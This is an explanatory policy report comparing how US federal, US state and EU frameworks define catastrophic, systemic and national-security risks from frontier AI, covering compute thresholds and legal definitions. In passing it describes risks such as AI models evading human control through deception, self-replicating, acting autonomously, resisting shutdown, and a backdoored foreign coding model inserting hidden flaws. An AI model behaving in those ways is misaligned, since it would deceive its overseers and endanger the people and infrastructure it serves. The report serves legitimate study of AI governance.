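# How US and EU frameworks define catastrophic and national-security risks from AI

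## The institutions and legal texts involved

Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the most capable AI models, and most of those rules start from a list of large-scale harms that developers must guard against. Both the US and EU lists include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025, also lists "harmful manipulation". Its wording, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An example is an influence campaign that uses a model to hold millions of personalised conversations and change how people vote. The frontier AI laws of California, New York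 and Illinois do not list manipulation, according to a July 2026 comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

A company that signs the Code must always assess all four risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. California does not require an assessment of manipulation, because its law targets a different kind of risk. The EU regulates "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The three states regulate "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. Manipulation may not meet that definition, since an influence campaign could swing an election without killing anyone. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate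 Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

The US, unlike the EU, has no single framework. State law binds developers, but Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, and the federal government's regime for testing models is voluntary. Any comparison with the EU therefore has to specify whether it covers state law or the federal regime.

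### Models, compute and uplift

An AI system, such as a chatbot, is a product that a company builds around a trained model. The *EU AI Act* (2024), as kept in the legislation archive AGORA, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most advanced models at the time, but the three state laws define it as a foundation model (one that learns from broad data and serves many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

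A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. Legislators count the total over a training run because it is a rough proxy for capability that is available before anyone has tested the model. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the states' threshold of 10^26. Some publications, including *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, define FLOPs as operations per second, but that measures hardware speed, and the legal thresholds count total operations.

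The EU and state compute thresholds also work differently. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but regulators may exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it, as METR explains. The states apply their 10^26 threshold without such adjustments and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These counts are uncertain and probably too low, since leading developers seldom publish their training compute. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that within a few years the EU threshold might cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

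CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Whether a model adds to CBRN danger depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would return provides almost no uplift, however alarming its text looks. The Code divides much the same idea into two tests. A model can significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which concerns novices, or it can significantly increase the impact an attacker achieves, which may matter most for skilled attackers. The Code uses the same two tests for cyberattacks.

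### Which texts bind, and whom

The AI Act is an EU regulation. Law professors Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that a regulation applies directly to companies, citizens and member states, whereas a directive requires member states to pass their own laws. The Act's articles and annexes are binding. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. They "do not bind on their own", according to an unofficial guide, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but courts use them to interpret the articles. American lawyers often give legislative history little weight, but Kaminski and Selbst call recitals "vitally important" because the EU's Court of Justice interprets a text by its declared purpose. Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative bodies, amended the Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,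 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act itself places duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, and the Code describes one way to meet them. METR points out that a company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's own objectives on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* page. Commission guidelines have even less legal force. They explain how the Commission reads the Act, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Companies still follow the guidelines closely because the Commission also enforces the Act.

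In the US, an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. It can impose duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and it cannot repeal a state's law. The Trump administration's December 2025 order on state AI laws created a task force to challenge them in court, CSIS reports. Congress could override those laws directly by passing a federal statute.

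California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish a safety framework, largely in its own terms, and makes that framework enforceable. According to METR, a developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

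Definitions in pending bills are evidence of what legislators want, but companies don't have to comply with them unless the bills become law, and the wording can change considerably before then. In July 2025, California legislators added to SB 53 a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final text. SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter California bill, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

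Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI did earlier. CSIS describes the executive order of June 2026 as a similar voluntary framework. The order can instruct agencies to run the scheme, but it does not oblige developers to join. The Code is also called voluntary, but the comparison is misleading because a developer that stays out of the federal scheme has no underlying federal testing duty to meet some other way.

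### The bodies in charge

In the EU, the main body is the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal standing. Under Article 3(47) of the Act, references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. Signatories of the Code send it their safety frameworks, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It is less certain that it has enough staff to use them. In July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to track where the technology was heading.

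The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is the US federal centre that evaluates AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body within the Department of Commerce. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to regulate or fine them. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks. Its expertise became relevant to AI policy once federal officials began to treat a model's hacking ability as the main thing to measure.

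The states mostly relied on existing agencies. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. METR lists the Department of Financial Services as the counterpart in New York, and both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency in Illinois. An emergency agency is better suited to receive reports about mass casualties than reports about discrimination or voter manipulation.

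### National security as a legal category

In EU law, national security limits what the Union may do. The Union has only the powers that its member states confer on it by treaty, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act gives this as a reason for Article 2(3), which excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public bodies or private firms.

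The word "exclusively" narrows the military exclusion considerably. If the police later use an army's system, the Act applies to that use, and it applies from the start to a system that a company sells for both defence and civilian purposes. When an army adopts a civilian system, however, its military use stays outside the Act. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the Act's separate exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". This difference probably matters little for large commercial models, since a model on general sale is not exclusively military.

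So the EU cannot base its rules for AI developers on a power to protect national security. It can regulate models as products on its internal market, which Kaminski and Selbst identify as the basis for the Act, and its legislators included "public security" in the definition of systemic risk. The distinction between national security and public security is thin. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) traces it to *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling in which the Court of Justice described national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU definitions of public security cover much the same interests. On her reading, the Court separates the two by gravity and timing: a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public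 security is general and permanent. She doubts that anyone can apply this test in advance, when a developer is putting a system on the market.

Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exclusion may be unlawful. In the 2020 ruling, the Court allowed the national-security exception only for purely governmental activity, but the AI Act extends it to private firms. Testing that argument would require a case before the Court. In the meantime, regulators can make practical use of the overlap. If a terrorist group tries to build a biological weapon with a model's help, pursuing the group is a national-security matter for the member states, but the Commission can still ask the developer how it assessed the model.

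In the United States, defence and foreign affairs belong to the federal government, and national security is a main ground on which a president can act without a new statute. The states have no such role and legislate under their general power to protect residents' health and safety, which fits laws that measure harm in deaths and dollars. Some federal action on AI is mandatory, despite the federal restraint on testing. In June 2026, the month of the voluntary order, the government also issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models.

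## 2023 to 2024: the first US and EU definitions

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined the kind of AI model that the federal government considered dangerous enough to monitor. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. They reached a political agreement that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 with its own definition of systemic risk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but according to CSIS, its compute threshold of 10^26 operations is still the reference point for most state bills.

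### Dual-use foundation models in the US order

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies the term to foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Such a model generally learns by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data. It counts as dual-use because it excels at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

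The order gives three examples. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The words "such as by" introduce the examples, so the definition could also cover other dangers, perhaps a model that lets amateurs disrupt payment systems. The order does not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, or define "serious".

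A model met the definition if it "could be easily modified" to perform the tasks, even if users received it with technical safeguards such as training to refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have the relevant knowledge, and someone with a copy of the model can often remove the refusals with a little extra training.

The order's opening section mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weakened competition alongside national security, and other parts of the order deal with these social harms. But none of them appears in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, on which the reporting duty depended. The American separation of security dangers from social harms therefore dates from 2023, under an administration that was worried about both.

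### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to impose duties on companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. A company had to describe its training runs and how it protected them, and disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters, which anyone with a copy can run). It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

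The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any testing they had done on a somewhat different set of dangers:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring and using biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
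- self-replication, meaning that a model copies itself to other machines

The interim list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception. The order assigned nuclear and chemical threats to the Department of Energy, which had to build its own tools for evaluating models. Self-replication is on the list but not in the definition, and is probably the closest item to a test for loss of control.

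The reporting clause required companies only to disclose information, not to reduce any risk, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. Under the interim rule, companies had to submit results only from tests they had run.

Commerce also had to decide which models were large enough to be reported. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the lower threshold, but a specialised protein model needs far less compute than a chatbot to be among the most capable of its kind. The interim rule set no minimum number of parameters, so a fairly small biology model could have to be reported even if it did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation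 model.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A separate clause, based on the president's emergency economic powers, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who used American machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold for such models was also 10^26 operations.

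### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, as a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by their intended use. A model with hundreds of uses does not fit that scheme. Kaminski and Selbst write that the drafters, instead of rewriting the bill, inserted separate provisions on general-purpose models and made the EU, not national authorities, responsible for supervising them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, notes that the rest of the Act has graded tiers of risk, while a general-purpose model either has systemic risk or does not.

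The definition of systemic risk depends on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so if it is read literally, a model that qualified in 2024 might no longer qualify two years later, even though it had not changed and people could do the same harm with it. Carey calls the definition recursive for this reason.

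Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in a single long sentence, and each phrase adds a condition or widens one.

The risk must be **"specific to the high-impact capabilities,"** meaning that it has to come from what the most capable models can do. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) regard this requirement as the definition's main flaw, because simpler machine-learning systems have produced biased decisions since the 2010s. If a hiring tool built on a leading model ranks women below equally qualified men, the definition may exclude that harm because an older and much weaker system could have caused it too.

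The phrase "a significant impact on the Union market" reflects the Act's legal basis in the EU's internal market. Hacker and colleagues call the restriction misguided. An attack on a hospital network would easily satisfy it, since hospitals buy and sell services, but the wording measures harms by their effect on the market, even when people would not normally describe them in commercial terms.

Under the definition, models can have a significant impact either "due to their reach" or due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A model could qualify through reach simply because thousands of companies have built it into their software. The negative effects need not have happened yet, so a provider cannot wait for a disaster before assessing the risk.

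The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a ..." The list therefore covers interference with rights such as privacy and non-discrimination as well as physical danger. Like the US order, it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial loss. "Society as a whole" is the broadest item, and the Act does not define it.

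In the phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain," the value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in hundreds of products from companies that had no part in training it.

Hacker and colleagues read the definition as requiring a risk to be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale. The risk from a leading model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would probably meet all three requirements. The risk from a biased hiring tool would arguably not be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though the definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights.

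Recital 110 makes that result less certain. Its examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page also lists risks identified by "international approaches": deliberate misuse, unintended problems of control, CBRN dangers (including lower barriers to entry), offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, self-replication, bias and disinformation. Recitals are not binding, but a court would find it hard to exclude discrimination altogether when the legislators had named it as an example.

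### Which models the Act covers, and what their providers must do

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk category if appropriate technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold without a new vote on the whole law.

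For a Commission decision, Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- performance on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and ability to learn new tasks
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
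- the number of registered end-users

Carey complains that the annex does not explain how to weigh its criteria against each other, so a provider below the compute threshold cannot easily predict whether its model will be designated. Most of the criteria measure the model rather than its role in society. Hacker and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, instead counts users, and that its strictest duties begin at 45 million a month, about a tenth of the EU's population, however simple the platform's technology.

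Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the capability test must notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks can start before training ends, once the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject an argument that lacks evidence. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

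This right of rebuttal bears on a dispute about Article 51. Under the article, a model has systemic risk if it meets "any" of the conditions, so high-impact capabilities would seem to be enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise every leading model would qualify, even one that could do no serious harm. Article 52 supports their reading, because a provider could not rebut the classification if high-impact capabilities were enough. But the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that legislators expected few providers to succeed.

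A provider of a systemic-risk model has four duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The duty to mitigate is the largest difference from the US order, which only required companies to describe the measures they had taken. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties, but Kaminski and Selbst note that these four still apply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and eventually impose binding measures.

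### The two thresholds in numbers

The six in the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs

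6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the US one. Its provider would have to notify the Commission and, unless its rebuttal succeeded, carry out the four duties of Article 55. Under the interim rule of the US order, it would have had nothing to report. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

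which is above both thresholds.

The smaller model is so close to the EU threshold that modest training choices decide whether it crosses it. Training on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion brings the total to 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption no longer applies. Few people would expect the two versions to differ much in danger. According to Carey, the EU total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Another 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would therefore put the 8-trillion-token version over the threshold.

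The tenfold gap between the thresholds already affected how many models exceeded each one in 2025, when Kaminski and Selbst found one model above 10^26 operations and about 20 above 10^25 in Epoch AI's data.

Neither compute threshold measures danger directly. Carey objects that a model below 10^25 could pose a systemic risk if someone integrated it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. He adds that developers can improve a model by spending more compute when it answers questions, which does not raise the training total. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about more efficient training methods. Both thresholds were meant as starting points. Under the Act, the Commission can designate smaller models and providers can rebut the presumption, which partly addresses these objections. The US order had a weaker remedy. It let Commerce replace the interim thresholds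 with better technical conditions and update them regularly.

### How the lists came to resemble each other

The order and Recital 110 describe several of the same dangers, partly in the same words, including lower barriers to CBRN weapons and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the American and European frameworks "evolved together" as the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in drafting them between late 2023 and 2025. For frontier AI, CSIS rejects an explanation based on the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules to other countries, often because global companies prefer to follow a single standard.

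The timing is strong evidence against EU influence on the order. Legislators had been adding general-purpose AI to the Act since 2022, but they had not agreed on the final text of that chapter when Biden signed the order. CSIS calls the order the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance and reports that EU negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark. This is evidence of American influence on the EU at least as much as of co-evolution, although the negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower.

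Recital 110 also has clear sources outside the EU. On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 group of large democracies announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers after talks that began in May 2023, as VentureBeat reported in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The G7 text, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns of models "making copies of themselves" and of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". The recital repeats both warnings almost word for word, along with the G7's concern about lower barriers to entry for weapons development, which Information Age quoted in *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*.

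The recital's wording on loss of control, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", comes instead from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU therefore compiled its list of dangers from advanced AI largely from two international texts, both less than six weeks old when the negotiators reached their deal.

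The best evidence for CSIS's claim is that the United States and the EU took part in both the G7 talks and the Bletchley summit. The final documents do not identify which government proposed which line, so the EU may have contributed wording that it later copied into its own law. The United States also accepted a wider range of harms in these talks than it included in its own definition. The G7 code covers bias, privacy and threats to democratic values, and Biden joined the other leaders in welcoming it (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2023). American officials evidently recognised those harms but did not make them a reason for companies to report their models.

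CSIS's evidence about shared experts is weaker for this period. Its examples are Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who worked on both the Code and a 2025 report on frontier AI for California's governor. The Code was drafted too late for either man's work on it to have shaped the AI Act, which was already in force when Bengio joined the drafting shortly after the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. Such overlaps may explain why the Code resembles the later state laws. For 2023, the documents support a narrower claim, that governments agreed on common lists in international talks and the EU then copied them into a recital.

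### A term borrowed from finance

"Systemic risk" had an established meaning in finance before it entered AI law. Hacker and colleagues trace its arrival in policy to a 1990 report on payments between banks, and the 2008 financial crisis made the term familiar. A 2010 EU regulation defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. When one bank fails, the banks that lent to it may be unable to pay their own creditors, and the failures spread. Regulators therefore study how institutions depend on each other as well as how sound each one is.

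Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act borrowed the term "systemic risk" but wrongly tied it to the capabilities of individual models. If most lenders in a country used similar mid-sized models to assess loans, and all of these models made the same mistake in a downturn, credit could dry up for an entire region, even though no model was near the frontier. This would be an obvious systemic risk in finance, but it probably would not count as one under Article 3(65), because it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would judge systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether the harm is collective and irreversible, and how far it can cascade.

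Carey objects instead that the term "systemic risk" is vague. Financial systemic risk arises mainly within a system of institutions that regulators already know, and past crises provide evidence of how it works. The risks of general-purpose AI depend largely on how models interact with society, and many are still speculative. In his view, the compute threshold and the test of high-impact capabilities identify models but do not specify which harms to prevent. He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which aimed to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the practice because removing the largest fish left a poorer breeding stock. AI regulators have even less settled science to rely on than fisheries regulators had.

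He also sees a gap between models and the products built on them. The duties on systemic risk apply to the model's provider, while a company that builds a general-purpose product on the model mostly has transparency duties, unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Yet people usually encounter the danger through the product. The gap is smaller where one company makes both, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, because the AI Office can then supervise the product too, as Kaminski and Selbst explain.

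The main reply to the charge of vagueness is that legislators deliberately left the details to a code of practice. CSIS describes the four duties in Article 55 as broadly worded and attributes this to the immaturity of the technology. Article 56 provides for a code that would identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and the Commission can update a code far more quickly than Parliament and the Council can amend a regulation. The US order similarly left "serious risk" undefined and the testing guidance to a standards body.

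Carey does not think the reply is good enough. More than a thousand participants helped draft the Code, including companies whose models it would cover, and those companies had much of the technical expertise. He expects such a process to favour risks that engineers can measure over risks to democracy or fundamental rights. The Code eventually named four risks that every signatory must assess, which removed much of the practical uncertainty. But it could not change Article 3(65), and a court would still have to decide what "society as a whole" means. The Act called for the Code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

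## October 2024 to July 2025: US federal policy narrows to national security

President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security on 24 October 2024, as his 2023 order had called for. Over the next nine months, the federal list of AI risks changed along with the administration. Chemical, biological and cyber risks stayed on the list except for a gap in January 2025. Model autonomy and harm to civil rights dropped off, and the Trump administration added the risk that Americans might adopt models built by foreign adversaries.

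### The tests in Biden's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing of leading models among three agencies. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

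The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two models before their release. Its testers had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

The last two items concern autonomy. A model that writes attack code when a hacker asks for it raises a cyber concern. If it then picks a target and breaks in without further instructions, it also raises an autonomy concern. The federal wording on control had already changed once under Biden, since the 2023 order described this area as the evasion of human control through deception. Autonomy and deception overlap only partly, because a highly autonomous model may do exactly what its operator wants, and a deceptive one may be able to do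 little on its own.

The Energy Department had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make them more capable. Its facilities could use "restricted data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. Private developers normally cannot access this data to check their models' answers, which gives them a practical reason to accept government help.

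Federal policy broadened slightly before it narrowed, because NSM-25 also brought social harms into model testing. The institute's tests had to address, "as appropriate", discrimination, bias, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression. Its guidance for developers had to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people. The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model had left out all of these harms.

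If testers found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer, but NSM-25 gave it no power to delay a release. The deadlines for building and running the tests all fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so his successor would decide how much of the programme went ahead.

### The revocation of the 2023 order

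Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions. The opening section criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, borders and climate but does not mention AI.

The revocation left NSM-25 in place. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, but he did not replace NSM-25 until June 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The instruction to test for autonomy and bias remained formally in force for more than sixteen months, although the administration had stopped mentioning either as a subject for testing.

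Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It mentions no weapons, cyber or control risks. The only fault in AI systems it identifies is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order uses "bias" to mean a political slant in a model's answers, whereas Biden's memorandum used it to mean discrimination against people.

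The order's omission of security risks has little significance, because its main purpose was to commission an action plan within 180 days and to clear away measures adopted under Biden's order. Officials had to identify any of those measures that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance", and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. If agencies could not do this immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

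### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Security risks returned to US federal policy on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and as industry's main contact for testing. The centre's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

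Those are the first three items of NSM-25's list, in the same order. The statement was probably adapted from that list, in which case the next item, "system autonomy", was left out deliberately. The omission of nuclear risk is less significant, because NSM-25 had already assigned it to the Energy Department. The centre's tasks also no longer included discrimination, privacy or free expression.

The statement does not define "demonstrable". Testers can already show that a model finds flaws in software, but they may struggle to show that a future model would resist being shut down. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider in this respect because it includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But the word "demonstrable" does not fully explain why the statement left out autonomy, because NSM-25 had treated autonomy as something the institute could test. The phrase "such as" also leaves the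 centre free to examine other risks.

CAISI's new task was to assess "malign foreign influence" and security weaknesses arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a foreign coding model might write sound software for most customers but insert a flaw whenever it detected the systems of an American power company. NSM-25's unclassified provisions on foreign threats mainly concerned spies and investors who might steal American technology or disrupt its supply chain, whereas CAISI would examine the risks of Americans choosing to use foreign products.

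Lutnick also gave CAISI the diplomatic role of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The statement does not name a government, but the EU was an obvious candidate because its rules for general-purpose models were due to start applying two months later.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan that Trump had commissioned, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, it was written by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second role as national security adviser. The plan warns of "novel national security risks" from the most powerful systems, naming cyberattacks, "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons" and new security vulnerabilities. It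 restores the nuclear and radiological risks missing from the June statement and adds explosives.

The plan gives an unusual reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. A test showing that an American model could help design a pathogen would also give officials some warning of what a Chinese model might do later.

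The plan's firmest requirement on biology applies to institutions that receive federal research funding. They would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting "voluntary attestation". The plan proposes no comparable duty for developers of AI models that might help someone design a pathogen.

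The plan repeats CAISI's task of examining adversaries' AI systems and specifically mentions the use of those systems in critical infrastructure. CAISI would also check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, according to the annotated text in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For American models, the plan would have NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them free of "top-down ideological bias".

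| Risk | NSM-25, October 2024 | Second Trump order, January 2025 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy or evasion of control | Yes, as "system autonomy" | No | No | Only as a research and reliability problem |
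| Foreign influence through adversaries' models | Not among its tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias or rights | Yes, including discrimination and privacy | Ideological bias only | No | Ideological bias only |

### What happened to loss of control

None of the Trump administration's documents from this period lists autonomy or evasion of control among the dangers federal testers should look for. However, the Action Plan has a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and robustness is a model's ability to work properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan says that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI's help.

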